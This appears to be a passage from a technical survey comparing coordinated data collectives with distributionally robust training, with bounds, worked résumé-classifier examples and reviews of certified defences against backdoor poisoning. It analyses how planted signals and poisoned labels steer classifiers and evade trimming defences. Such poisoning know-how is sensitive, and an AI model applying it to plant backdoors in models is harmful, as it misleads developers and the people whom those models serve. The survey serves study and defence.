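A classifier that does better than fα on validation data in which the collective is overrepresented must therefore give the collective more success.

The published proposition omits the factor 1−α and is false without it, although the proof in the appendix contains the same decomposition. For example, if β = 1, the validation data consist only of the collective's examples, so validation accuracy equals success. Suppose α is 0.3 and success rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The published inequality would require this gain of 0.5 to be at least 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. With the factor restored, both sides are 0.5. The error is negligible for a collective of 0.1% and about 11% for a collective of 10%.

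Dividing by β − α reverses the inequality if the collective is underrepresented in the validation data. For β < α,

S(fα) − S(f) ≥ (1−α) · (AV(f) − AV(fα))/(α−β).

If the collective is 30% of the training data and the validation data contains none of its examples, a classifier with validation accuracy 10 percentage points above that of fα must give the collective at least 23 points less success. This is consistent with the result on Waterbirds but doesn't fully explain it, because if a signal never appears in the base data, a classifier can be perfect on the base distribution and still give the collective complete success. A developer using validation data without the collective would then have no reason to prefer a classifier on which the collective fails. In practice, the network must have been fitting the clean images at the expense of the collective's in the epochs that did best on clean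 images.

The derivation holds for any f, including a model trained by ERM. Validation data can only be used to select among candidates that have already been trained, and CVaR-DRO adds a series of very different ones. If the validation data come from the same mixture as the training data, β equals α, and no candidate can beat the Bayes classifier on them.

Very high values of β also make success harder to interpret. When the validation data consist only of the collective's examples, a classifier that gives every input the target label has perfect validation accuracy and perfect success without having learned to associate that label with the signal. Ruling this out would also require checking the selected model's accuracy on unmarked inputs.

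### Who supplies the validation data

If a platform holds back a random part of its users' data for validation, a collective's share of the validation data (β) equals its share of the training data (α). A platform that collects validation data separately, for example by paying people to label a small sample, can make β practically zero. A collective cannot easily raise β above α unless the developer gives that group special attention.

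Developers who use these methods often give rare groups a larger share of the validation data than of the training data. In the Waterbirds validation set, landbirds and waterbirds are each split evenly between land and water backgrounds, so half of the waterbirds appear on land, compared with 5% in the training data. If a developer treated marked résumés as a group and balanced the validation data in the same way, a collective of 1% could have a β many times larger than α.

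The reweighting methods also need such validation data to work as intended. Liu and colleagues chose all settings twice, once by average validation accuracy and once by validation accuracy on the worst-off group. The table shows the resulting test accuracy on the worst-off group.

| Method | Waterbirds, settings chosen by average | Waterbirds, by worst-off group | CelebA, settings chosen by average | CelebA, by worst-off group |
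|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR-DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs, and the task is to predict whether the person is blond. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, all three methods did worse than ERM when the developer looked only at average accuracy. ERM's settings were also chosen for accuracy on the worst-off group, and its accuracy on that group was 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA.

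The validation set can be small. JTT reached 86.9% accuracy on the worst-off group of Waterbirds when the researchers tuned it on 119 images instead of the full validation set, though accuracy dropped to 76.0% with half as many. A developer could check 119 images by hand, which would be unrealistic for the training data. However, someone has to decide which groups to label, and they may not think of a collective's mark.

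### Signals that are easy or hard to learn

The three remaining experiments by Ben-Dov and colleagues use ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without reweighting, to study its simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first and ignore complicated ones that add little. This bias also matters for two-stage methods because it determines which examples the identification model gets wrong.

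In one experiment, the label of a point in the plane could be predicted equally well from a single threshold on its horizontal coordinate or from several thresholds on its vertical coordinate. The collective wanted all points in the lower half to receive its chosen label. It was more successful when the vertical rule had more thresholds, because the network then relied on the horizontal coordinate and the vertical pattern in the base data interfered less with the collective's goal.

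Another experiment paired a photograph of a car or a truck with a handwritten zero or one. The photograph determined the label, and the researchers varied how strongly the digit was correlated with the label. Members of the collective replaced their photograph with one of 100 chosen images and labeled it "truck". The collective did worse when the digit reliably predicted the label, because the network made little use of the photographs, which contained the collective's signal.

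The last experiment used a plane divided into horizontal strips with alternating labels, and the collective labelled the entire left half as positive. Adding strips made the real task harder without complicating the collective's rule, and smaller collectives could then succeed.

A feature that the network ignores can therefore be a good or a bad place for a signal. It is good if the network ignores only the opposing pattern, and bad if it ignores the signal as well. Ben-Dov and colleagues cover both cases with a theorem that replaces the base distribution P0 by any other distribution Q0. Let ω be the share of marked inputs on which the trained classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier for αP* + (1−α)Q0. Hardt's bound applies to that Bayes classifier, with the uniqueness and label gap computed under Q0. The disagreement can lower success by at most ω, so the trained classifier's success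 is at least

1 − ((1−α)/α) · Q0(X*) · Δ(Q0) − ω.

The published version subtracts ω/(1−ω), which is slightly more than necessary. The theorem is correct but of little use for prediction, because ω depends on the trained classifier, and anyone who can calculate ω can also mark some inputs and measure success directly.

Because of simplicity bias, JTT's identification model may learn a conspicuous mark early, and the members' examples then lose their extra weight. Examples with a more complicated mark stay in the error set for longer and keep the extra weight, but the final model also has more trouble learning the mark. The formula for the effective size covers only the weight, so an organiser can't use it to decide which kind of mark is better.

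### How far the evidence reaches

These experiments show that the choice of learning algorithm can considerably raise or lower a collective's success. They are weaker evidence about f-divergence balls. JTT trains on one fixed distribution, and Learning from Failure calculates its weights by comparing two networks. Neither result contradicts the theorems of Hu and colleagues, which concern learners that minimise a worst-case loss. CVaR-DRO is closer to the theory, but the success measured with it depended on which epoch the developer kept, and a theorem about the minimiser does not cover that choice. No experiment in the paper varies the radius of a KL or χ² ball.

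Ben-Dov and colleagues also do not report the values of λ, T, τ and κ in their runs, so readers can't calculate the effective sizes the formula predicts and compare them with the observed success. A direct test would record the identification model's error rates on members and non-members at every collective size, then train an ordinary model on a collective whose actual size equals the predicted b. If effective size determines success, the ordinary model should be about as easy to steer as the reweighted one, apart from differences in which examples carry the weight.

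The experiments also cover a narrow range of tasks. They use small synthetic datasets and standard image collections, and the collective always plants a signal and controls its members' labels. Ben-Dov and colleagues leave other goals, such as making a classifier ignore a feature, to future work. The feature-only strategy could behave quite differently under JTT, because all of its marked examples have correct labels and the identification model may classify many of them correctly from the start.

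Later papers have mostly studied other questions. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies collectives under differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's data, and cites Ben-Dov and colleagues as evidence that properties of the algorithm matter. Battiloro and colleagues examine several collectives acting on the same classifier. Karan and colleagues found that mistakes in members' labels do more damage than other mistakes, which could matter under JTT. If a member adds the mark but keeps an ordinary label, the example contradicts the signal, so it enters the error set and gains weight once the identification model has learned the signal.

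## Using the ball to bound damage to unmanipulated data

A collective that plants a signal may also make the classifier worse for people outside the collective. The developer can't measure this damage directly, because the training data mix edited and unedited résumés. However, the worst-case loss over a ball is at least as high as the loss on any distribution inside it. If the ball around the observed mixture Pα is large enough to contain the base distribution P0, its worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss on unmanipulated data.

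### How large the ball has to be

The mixture contains the base distribution with weight 1−α, so Pα(z) is at least (1−α)P0(z) for every example z. The density ratio r = P0/Pα therefore never exceeds 1/(1−α). This gives a sufficient size for each kind of set:

- CVaR caps every ratio at 1/κ, so κ = 1−α is enough.
- For total variation, P0(A) − Pα(A) = α(P0(A) − P*(A)) for any event A. This is at most α, so a radius of α is enough.
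- The KL divergence is the average of log r under P0, which is at most −log(1−α).
- The χ² divergence is E_Pα[r²] − 1. This equals E_P0[r] − 1, which is at most α/(1−α).

If the members' edited data do not overlap with the base data, r equals 1/(1−α) on all base data and all four limits are exact, so no smaller setting works for every collective.

Suppose the collective supplies 5% of the data and the classifier is wrong on 8% of the observed data, including the members' examples. With CVaR, the base error is at most 0.08/0.95, or 8.4%. With χ², it is at most 0.08 + √(0.0526 × 0.08 × 0.92), or 14.2%. The table also shows the largest share of the weight that the collective can receive under each set if its examples are recognisable.

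| Uncertainty set | Setting that covers P0 | Value at α = 5% | Bound on base error | Collective's largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | κ = 1−α | 0.95 | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Total variation | δ = α | 0.05 | 13% | 10% |
| χ² | δ = α/(1−α) | 0.053 | 14.2% | 10% |
| KL | δ = −log(1−α) | 0.051 | 18.0% | 13.3% |

A ball that only has to cover the base distribution is much smaller than one that has to cover every group that makes up 10% of the data, so it gives the collective little extra weight.

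### Why CVaR gives the lowest bound

A distribution Q satisfies the CVaR cap at κ = 1−α exactly when the observed mixture Pα can be written as (1−α)Q + αR for some distribution R. The cap ensures that Pα − (1−α)Q is never negative, and dividing this remainder by α gives R. If members may submit anything, the base distribution could therefore be any Q that satisfies the cap, and only those. So no method that knows only α and the observed data can guarantee a smaller upper bound on the base distribution's loss than the worst-case loss over this set.

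The other sets contain distributions that cannot be the base distribution. In the example, the worst Q in the χ² ball has an error of 14.2%. If this were the base error, unedited résumés alone would contribute 0.95 × 14.2%, or 13.5%, to the observed error, which is only 8%.

The same reasoning gives the CVaR bound without a ball. Base data contribute (1−α) times the base error to the observed error, so the base error is at most the observed error divided by 1−α. This holds for any classifier, including one trained by ERM. Hu and colleagues' theorem implies that robust training with 0–1 loss would normally select the same classifier as ERM, so the certificate is not in itself a reason to train robustly.

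With other losses, minimising the bound can increase the damage. In the earlier single-number example, with all base points at 0 and now a collective of 5% at 1, ERM picks 0.05. CVaR with κ = 0.95 leaves out some base points, because they have the lowest losses, and picks 0.053. Leaving out the 5% of points with the highest losses would instead give 0, the best value for the base data. For this reason, Li and colleagues describe CVaR training as the opposite of robust estimation from contaminated data.

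The covering argument also limits the damage before training. Let e0 be the lowest base error of any classifier in the class. On the mixture, that classifier is wrong on at most α + (1−α)e0 of the data. ERM with 0–1 loss finds a classifier with an observed error no higher than this, and dividing by 1−α shows that its base error is at most

e0 + α/(1−α).

A collective of 5% can therefore raise the base error by at most 5.3 percentage points, whatever rule it follows. It can come close to this limit. If 5.2% of the base résumés are copies of a stock text and all members submit that text with a different label, the members slightly outnumber the copies. An optimal classifier then adopts the members' label and misclassifies all the copies.

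### Who joins, and how many

The developer cannot determine α from the observed data alone, since any dataset could have come from a population with no collective. The developer needs an upper limit from elsewhere, such as the number of accounts that could plausibly coordinate. Overestimating α loosens the CVaR bound only slightly. With an observed error of 8%, the bound is 8.4% if the developer assumes an α of 5%, 8.9% for 10%, and 10% for 20%. The total variation bound rises by one percentage point for every point added to α.

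The assumption that the remaining data still follow P0 is harder to defend. Suppose web developers make up 10% of the population and half of them form a collective of 5%, whose edited résumés no longer look like ordinary ones. Ordinary web developer résumés then make up 5% of the data but 10% of the base distribution. Suppose a classifier misclassifies all the ordinary web developer résumés and another 3% of the data from other occupations, but none of the members' examples. Its observed error is 8% and its base error is 13%, so the CVaR certificate of 8.4% is false.

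To cover this case, the developer has to replace α with the highest participation rate in any subgroup. That rate is one half here, which gives κ = 0.5 and a bound of 16%. If every web developer joined, the base distribution would contain résumés that are missing from the observed data, and no reweighting could restore them.

The total variation bound holds even when recruitment is selective. When a fraction α of people change their data, the probability of any event changes by at most α, whoever they are. The base error is therefore at most the observed error plus α, a sum of exactly 13% in the example. The argument also covers the contamination model of Li and colleagues, in which an adversary inspects the clean sample before choosing which examples to replace. CVaR gives a smaller upper bound only because it assumes that membership in the collective is independent of the data.

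### From a sample to the base distribution

The argument so far compares full distributions, but a developer has only a finite sample. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, point out that a ball around a sample generally contains only discrete distributions. A continuous base distribution therefore lies outside the ball, however many examples the developer collects.

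The developer can estimate the error on the mixture first and then apply the covering argument. Suppose the developer measured the 8% on 10,000 résumés kept out of training. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error on the full mixture is at most 9.2% with 95% confidence. Dividing by 0.95 gives a bound of 9.7% on the base error. If the 8% came from the training data, the developer would also have to allow for overfitting.

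Weber and colleagues use this order for another f-divergence, the squared Hellinger distance, which is one minus the sum of √(P(z)Q(z)) over all z. Their bound applies to any bounded loss, including the error rate, and requires only the mean and variance of the loss, so it works for large neural networks. They wrote it for changes between training and deployment, but it also covers a collective, because the squared Hellinger distance between P0 and Pα is at most 1 − √(1−α). For an observed error e, their formula then simplifies to

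base error ≤ e + α(1−2e) + 2√(α(1−α)e(1−e)).

In the example this is 24%, higher than all the bounds in the table. But the Hellinger distance has the advantage of obeying the triangle inequality, so the developer can add an allowance for other changes in the population. The collective accounts for a distance of about 0.16, and adding 0.1 for later drift raises the bound to 37%.

Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, build sampling error into the uncertainty set. Their set lets a fraction α of the observed data move anywhere, then adds every distribution from which the resulting dataset could plausibly have come, as measured by a KL radius ρ. This KL divergence takes the two distributions in the reverse of the usual order, so the set can contain distributions that include examples outside the sample. If poisoning affects less than a fraction α of n examples,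 the worst-case loss is at least the test loss for all model parameters at once, with probability at least 1 − exp(−ρn + O(1)). The O(1) term depends on the size of the space of possible examples, but not on the number of parameters.

Bennouna and colleagues assigned random wrong labels to up to 25% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The computed worst-case loss exceeded the test loss whenever α was roughly equal to or greater than the share of changed labels. Setting α too high made the model overly cautious and lowered its performance. Random label errors are easier to handle than a coordinated signal, so the experiment tests the bound under mild conditions.

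### An earlier certificate with a Wasserstein ball

Farokhi (2020), in *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, had already applied the covering argument to poisoned data, with a Wasserstein ball. His training distribution is the same mixture as in Hardt's model, with an attacker's distribution in place of P*. Because the Wasserstein distance W is convex, the mixture lies within αW(P*, P0) of the base distribution. The sample lies within a further distance ζ of the mixture with high probability. A ball of radius

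αW(P*, P0) + ζ

around the sample therefore contains P0, and the worst-case loss over this ball bounds the loss on clean data.

Farokhi minimises an upper bound on this worst-case loss. The bound is the average loss plus the radius times the most the loss can change per unit of distance. For logistic regression, the second term is again a penalty on large parameters.

The Wasserstein radius depends on how far the members moved their data. Suppose a collective of 5% inserts 20 dashes into each of its résumés and changes no labels. If distance is the number of edited characters, the collective adds at most 0.05 × 20 to the radius, or one character per résumé on average. An f-divergence ball has to cover the same α however small the edits are. But the developer doesn't know P* or P0, so any estimate of W(P*, P0) is a guess about the members' edits.

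The sampling term ζ is also a serious obstacle, because it shrinks only as n^(−1/p) for data with p > 2 dimensions. One of the paper's datasets describes red wines by eleven measurements and a quality score, so p is 12, and halving ζ would take 4,096 times as much data.

Farokhi trained linear and logistic regression models on three datasets, replaced some features with noise or changed some labels, and tried several strengths of the penalty. With enough poisoned data, penalised models did better on clean test data, but they did worse on the wine data without poisoning. These results support penalising large parameters. The experiments do not calculate the radius, and they provide little evidence of how tight the certificate is.

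### A low base error does not limit a rare signal

All these bounds apply to the classifier's errors on base data. If the base data never contain the signal, the certificate is the same whether the success S is zero or one.

A base error can limit success only if some base inputs carry the signal. Suppose exactly a fraction ξ do, they look like typical inputs to which somebody has added the signal, and none of them truly has the target label. The classifier predicts the target label for a fraction S of them, and each such prediction is an error. The base error is therefore at least ξS, which gives

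S ≤ observed error / ((1−α)ξ).

With α = ξ = 1% and an observed error of 0.5%, success is at most about 50%. If the signal is half as common, the bound rises to 100%, and for rarer signals the formula doesn't limit success at all.

An observed error this low is possible under the feature-only strategy, but not if all members also claim the target label. Half of the marked examples would then have the target label and half would have other labels, so every classifier would be wrong on about 1% of the data.

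For a rare signal and false labels, a low observed error is actually good news for the collective. Since accuracy on the members' examples equals S, they contribute α(1−S) to the observed error. Hence

S ≥ 1 − observed error/α.

If a collective supplies 1% of the data and the observed error is 0.1%, its success is at least 90%. The same measurement implies that the base error is at most about 0.1%. A developer who looks only at the bound on base error would conclude that the collective did no harm.

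Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove that this combination occurs in simple models. Suppose the base data vary in only s of d dimensions and some linear classifier labels them all correctly. Members add a fixed vector in an unused direction to their examples and claim the other label. The classifier's weight on that direction doesn't affect base inputs, so it can fit both the base data and the members' examples perfectly. With enough examples of each kind, any learner that reaches zero training error has, with high probability, low base error and high success on marked inputs.

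The number of examples the members need does not grow with the amount of clean data, so their share of the data can be arbitrarily small. The members also do not need to know which directions are unused. A random direction works with high probability if the base data lie at least γ from the decision boundary and d is at least of order s log(s)/γ².

Manoj and Blum call the underlying property memorisation capacity. It is the number of separate sets of inputs on which a class of models can produce any labels without changing its predictions on base data, except in cases with probability zero. If this capacity is positive, even perfect accuracy on base data leaves the predictions on some inputs unconstrained.

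They also describe a case where the developer could notice the attack. Suppose a linear classifier separates the clean data with margin γ, and the members' edits have length at most γ. If enough members claim the wrong label, no linear classifier can separate all the training examples with margin γ. A developer who knows that the clean data allow this margin would see that something is wrong. An f-divergence ball does not use this knowledge about the clean data.

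### Certificates that include the mark

To limit the collective's success directly, the uncertainty set would have to include new inputs that carry the signal, paired with their true labels. An f-divergence ball cannot include these if every example in the data that carries the signal has the target label, because reweighting adds no new examples.

The certificate of Bennouna and colleagues can cover marked inputs because it also allows every test input to change within a set that the developer chooses. If that set includes the mark, the worst-case loss bounds the loss on marked inputs with their true labels. The bound is high for a model that has learned the mark, since adding the mark to an ordinary input causes an error. In practice, their algorithm uses gradient steps to search for harmful changes and may not find the mark. The computed loss can then be too low to be a valid bound.

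Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, apply f-divergences to a randomised training procedure instead. They train thousands of models on small random samples of the data, with random noise added to the features, and output the label with the most votes. They then bound the divergence between the procedure's noisy inputs with and without an attack. If the winning label's lead is too large for this divergence to overturn, no attack within the assumed limits changes the prediction.

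Suppose each model trains on 50 random examples and members have edited 1% of the data without changing labels. A sample contains no edited examples with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Without noise, the bound counts all other samples toward the total variation distance, which is therefore about 39%. In the worst case, that share of the votes moves from the leading label to the runner-up, so the certificate requires a lead of about 79 percentage points.

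Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation twice the length of each edit makes an edited example hard to distinguish from the original. The distance falls to 8.6% by Rose and Oprea's formula, and the required lead is about 17 points. If somebody also adds a mark of the same length to the test input, the distance is 23% and the required lead is 47 points. Any prediction with a larger lead stays the same, even if the base data never contain the mark.

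On a two-class version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Rose and Oprea certified correct predictions for over 45% of test images when an attacker could edit 2% of the training images and mark the test image. An earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set could not certify any predictions when more than 0.5% of the training images were edited. Rose and Oprea's method needs an ensemble of 10,000 models, and the edits have to be small. In their MNIST experiments without a mark on the test image, noise gave a substantial advantage over random sampling alone for edits up to length 1, but almost none for edits up to length 2. Stronger noise can hide larger edits, but it also makes the individual models less accurate, which shrinks the winning class's lead in votes.

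## Telling a rare group from planted data

Robust training raises the weight of examples with high losses because they may come from a group that ordinary training neglects. A collective's examples also have high losses until the model learns the planted signal. A learner that sees only the examples and their losses can't help the neglected group without also helping the collective.

### One dataset with two explanations

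Suppose 1% of the résumés on the platform have a dash after every twentieth word and the label "software developer". They could belong to graduates of a programming school that gives out a template with these dashes, who really are software developers. Or they could belong to freelancers from all occupations who agreed to add the dashes and claim the label. If the graduates' résumés otherwise look like everybody else's, the data are the same in both cases, so a learner returns the same classifier.

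If the first explanation is true, the classifier's accuracy on the marked résumés is its accuracy on a rare group. If the second is true, the same accuracy is the collective's success S, because under the feature-label strategy S is the accuracy on the collective's distribution P*. A method that guarantees 90% accuracy for every group of 1% therefore also guarantees 90% success to this collective. Conversely, a method that keeps the success of every such collective below 10% also keeps the accuracy for the graduates below 10%.

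To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs information from outside the dataset, such as verified labels for some of the marked résumés or an assumption about what ordinary data look like.

Verifying labels doesn't settle every case, because a collective can also be a neglected group. Suppose the classifier often misses the skills of self-taught programmers, and they agree to add the dash and claim a label that is true for them. Giving their examples extra weight corrects a real failure, but it also trains the classifier to give that label to anyone who copies the dash.

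### Whether a collective is an adversary

Hardt and colleagues see a collective as people who pursue legitimate interests with their own data. Research on data poisoning instead assumes an adversary. In the contamination model of Li and colleagues, for example, only the loss on the clean distribution counts.

The mathematics does not depend on the members' motives. "Adversary" here means that a guarantee must hold for the worst possible edits, so a developer can use one without thinking the members are malicious. However, a method that discards the members' examples is not neutral, because it treats their data as errors.

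The case for doing so is strongest when the planted labels are false, because clients who search for software developers would find people without the skills, and real developers would lose work to them. The case is much weaker under the feature-only strategy, where every label is true and the members have changed only the punctuation of their résumés. The classifier's developer would have welcomed the same examples from a group with an unusual template. The decision depends on whether the labels are true and whose interests the classifier should serve, and neither a loss value nor a divergence measures these.

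### Errors before and after training

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, trace the conflict to timing. DRO protects against a shift after training, when the model is used on a population that differs from its training data. Robust statistics, the study of estimation from data with errors and outliers, deals with contamination before training.

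The order affects the objective. If the shift is still to come, the developer can only prepare for the worst, which leads to the min-max problem of DRO. If the contamination has already happened, the developer can try to undo it. Blanchet and colleagues describe this with a set R of distributions that the data could have had before the contamination, and a min-min problem:

minimise over θ: min over Q in R of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)].

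This is a best-case objective. It picks the candidate distribution that the model fits best and so lowers the weight of high-loss examples.

The two objectives can share the same set of candidates. Suppose R contains every Q that remains after removing a fraction ε of the data. (This ε is not the classifier error in Hardt's theorem.) CVaR at κ = 1−ε takes the highest average loss over this set. The best-case objective takes the lowest, which leaves out the worst-predicted examples and is known as trimming.

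The choice of objective greatly affects the weight of a single example. In the earlier case of ten résumés, the worst Q in a χ² ball with δ = 0.5 gave the one badly predicted résumé 31% of the weight. The best Q in the same ball gives it none, since removing a tenth of the data requires a radius of only 0.11.

A collective edits data before training, while the developer wants to protect rare groups after training. The developer would therefore like to remove the contamination first and then train for the worst case.

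### DORO

Zhai and colleagues combine the two steps in DORO, short for distributional and outlier robust optimisation. They first trained small neural networks on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. Networks trained with CVaR or a χ² ball were less accurate than those trained with ERM, both on average and on the worst-off of four groups defined by race and sex. The accuracy of the CVaR and χ² networks also jumped up and down during training, although the robust loss fell steadily.

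The researchers then trained a model by ERM, removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining data, both robust methods were accurate and stable. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM changed only slightly, but the robust methods became much worse and unstable again. This is good evidence that outliers harm robust training. But the procedure removes whatever the model fits badly, which could include a small group of valid examples, and accuracy on four much broader groups would not reveal that.

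DORO assumes that the training distribution is a mixture (1−ε)P + εP̃, where P is clean and P̃ is arbitrary. Its objective is

inf over P′ of { sup over Q in the ball around P′ of E_Q[ℓ] },

where P′ ranges over the distributions that remain after removing a fraction ε of the training data. The algorithm approximates this in each training step:

1. Draw a random batch of n examples and sort them by loss.
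2. Discard the εn examples with the highest losses, rounded down to a whole number.
3. Compute the robust loss of the remaining examples from its dual form and take a gradient step to reduce it.

With CVaR, n = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.1, the algorithm discards the ten examples with the highest losses. The next 99 share all the weight equally, and the other 891 get none. If a collective has ten examples in the batch, or 1%, and these have the highest losses, it gets no weight. If ten mislabelled examples from other people have higher losses, the algorithm discards those instead, and the collective gets 10/99 of the weight, or 10.1%.

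The discarding can hurt a rare group in the same way. For the error rate, the cost in protection is easy to calculate. Take a group that makes up a fraction κ of the clean data, and suppose the classifier is wrong on a fraction e of it. These errors make up at least (1−ε)κe of the training data, and discarding removes at most ε. As a share of the remaining data, at least κe − ε/(1−ε) is left, and CVaR at level κ divides this by κ. Hence

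e ≤ DORO error + ε/((1−ε)κ).

With ε = 0.01, the last term is about 10 percentage points for a group of 10% and 50 points for a group of 2%. For a group of 1% it exceeds 100 points, so the classifier can be wrong on the entire group while the DORO error is zero. Protecting against a collective of a given size removes the protection for genuine groups of about the same size.

Zhai and colleagues prove a more general bound that also covers unbounded losses. The loss of the worst-off group is at most the larger of three times the DORO loss and (3σ/κ)·√(ε/(1−ε)), where σ² bounds the average squared loss on clean data. For error rates, this is much looser than the bound above. With σ = 1, κ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the second quantity is about 3, so the bound gives no information about an error rate, which cannot exceed 1.

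If the loss has a bounded fourth moment, the minimiser of the DORO objective has a robust loss on the clean data that exceeds the best model's by an amount of order ε^(3/4) for CVaR and ε^(1/4) for χ². No method can improve on these rates in general. For ε = 1%, ε^(3/4) is about 0.03 and ε^(1/4) is about 0.32. The difference fits the earlier finding that a χ² ball can give a very small group far more weight than CVaR can.

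### DORO in experiments

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on COMPAS, CelebA (celebrity photographs) and CivilComments (online comments labelled as toxic or not). They defined 16 overlapping groups in each of the two larger datasets. The table shows accuracy on the worst-off group.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
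| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| χ² | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| χ² with DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

DORO improved the robust method in all six comparisons, but some of the gains are small. For χ² on CelebA, the gain of 0.6 points is well within the margin of error, and average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.2%. DORO also made training steadier. On CelebA, it reduced the standard deviation of CVaR's worst-group accuracy across epochs from 21 points to 17.

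The best discard fraction on CelebA was 0.5%, and larger fractions eventually lowered accuracy on the worst-off group. The researchers conjecture that about 0.5% of the data are outliers. Accuracy may also have fallen because the smallest group makes up only about 0.8% of the data, so discarding 1% could remove the whole group.

Most of the outliers in these experiments were natural errors, the rest were random label flips, and none were coordinated. The training algorithm does not need group labels, but the reported results depend on them, because the researchers chose the settings and the best epoch by accuracy on the worst-off group in the validation data. When they tried to choose a model without group labels, none of their strategies worked well.

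### Planted examples with low losses

Trimming can remove a collective's examples only while their losses are high. At the start of training, a network predicts all examples about equally badly, so trimming discards examples nearly at random. A conspicuous mark may be among the first things the network learns. Once it has learned the mark, the members' examples have low losses, and trimming discards other people's unusual résumés instead.

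When batches are small, the algorithm fails to discard some planted examples even if their losses stay high. Suppose a collective supplies 1% of the data, ε is also 1% and a batch has 128 examples. The algorithm discards one example per batch, but 37% of the batches contain at least two of the collective's examples. With CVaR at κ = 0.1, each planted example that remains gets about 8% of the weight in its batch. Averaged over all batches, the collective gets 4.4% of the weight. That is less than the 10% it would get under CVaR alone, but more than four times its share under ERM.

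Exact minimisation doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a signal never occurs in the base data, and 3% of the base labels are errors that no classifier can predict. A classifier that ignores the signal is wrong on these errors and on the collective's 1%, or 3.97% of the training data in total. A classifier that learns the signal is wrong on only 2.97%. After discarding 1% of the data, the error rates are 3.0% and 2.0%, and CVaR at κ = 0.1 raises them to 30% and 20%. The classifier that learned the signal therefore has the lower DORO objective.

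In general, under 0–1 loss, the DORO error depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error rate. It is zero when that rate is at most ε, then increases with the rate until it reaches one. In the range where it increases, DORO chooses the same classifier as ERM, as Hu and colleagues proved for robust training without trimming. When ordinary error rates are at most ε, a classifier that learned the signal can tie with one that ignored it.

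Trimming does help when the model can't fit both the collective and everybody else. In the stock-text example, the collective supplied 5% of the data, another 9.5% had the same text with a different label, and ordinary cross-entropy training gave the target label a probability of 34%. Discarding the 5% of examples with the highest loss removes the collective's examples and lowers that probability to zero. But trimming removes whichever side is smaller. If the collective supplied 10% of the data, the examples with the other label would make up 9%, and discarding 10% would remove all of them.

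Li and colleagues give an example in which trimming keeps the planted points because the starting estimate is already biased towards them. The task is to estimate the mean of d-dimensional data whose clean points follow a standard normal distribution. The loss is the squared distance, and κ = 1, so DORO reduces to trimming. The adversary puts a fraction ε of the points at distance √d from zero along the first axis. In high dimensions nearly all clean points are also about √d from zero, so distance from zero does not distinguish the planted points from the clean ones.

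With d = 10,000 and ε = 5%, the planted points are at 100 on the first axis. The algorithm starts from the average of all the data, which is at 5. The planted points' squared distance from that average is 95², or 9,025, while the clean points' squared distance is about 10,025, with a standard deviation of about 140. Trimming therefore discards only clean points. The planted points then make up 5.3% of the remaining data, and the estimate moves from 5 to about 5.3, farther from the true mean.

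A method from robust statistics succeeds here because it uses direction as well as loss. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, lowers the weight of the points farthest out in that direction, and repeats. In the example, the variance is about 476 along the first axis and about 1 in every other direction, so the planted points stand out. If the clean data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the remaining error is of order σ√ε, whatever the dimension. In the example, σ√ε is about 0.22.

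The bound on σ is the outside information that separates planted points from a real group. If 5% of the clean data were at 100, σ would be about 22 and σ√ε about 4.9. The guarantee would then allow an error about as large as the effect of removing the entire group.

### Treating corruption and shift separately

Li and colleagues build this kind of estimator into robust training. They assume that an adversary first corrupts a fraction ε of the training data, and that the population then shifts between training and use. They model the shift as a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the clean distribution P0. The problem reduces to ordinary learning from corrupted data when there is no shift, and to ordinary Wasserstein DRO when there is no corruption. They avoid f-divergence sets because these can amplify the effect of outliers.

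Their guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The model is a generalised linear model, which means that its loss depends on the features x only through the score w·x.
- The loss is convex in the score and changes by at most ζ per unit of score. Logistic and hinge losses qualify. The algorithm also needs a certain optimisation step for the loss to be easy to compute.
- The clean features have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. The labels can be arbitrary.
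- The shift after training changes features but not labels.
- The fraction ε is below one half, and the number of examples is at least of order d/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

For these models, the worst-case loss is the average loss on P0 plus the penalty ρζ‖w‖. The learner can't compute an average over P0 from corrupted data. However, the gradient of the average loss is an average of feature vectors, each multiplied by the slope of its loss. Because the slopes are bounded, the multiplied vectors also have bounded variance, so the learner can apply the robust mean estimator to them in every step. The learned weight vector has a worst-case loss within order σζ√ε·‖w*‖ of the optimum, where w* is the best weight vector. The bound has no further dependence on the dimension.

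This guarantee can also limit a collective's success. If the signal moves every feature vector by at most ρ, adding it to the base distribution while keeping the true labels gives a distribution in the Wasserstein ball. The worst-case loss is therefore at least the loss on the marked inputs. The hinge loss is never smaller than the classification error, so a low worst-case hinge loss means that few marked inputs get a wrong label. The f-divergence certificates could not provide this for an unused signal. However, making the corrupted fraction a hundred times smaller makes the error term only ten times smaller. The method also covers only signals that move inputs a short distance in the chosen feature space.

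Li and colleagues largely avoid the conflict by protecting against a different kind of shift. The Wasserstein ball protects against small changes to everybody's features, and the training objective doesn't give a neglected group extra weight, so the method doesn't replace DRO for rare groups.

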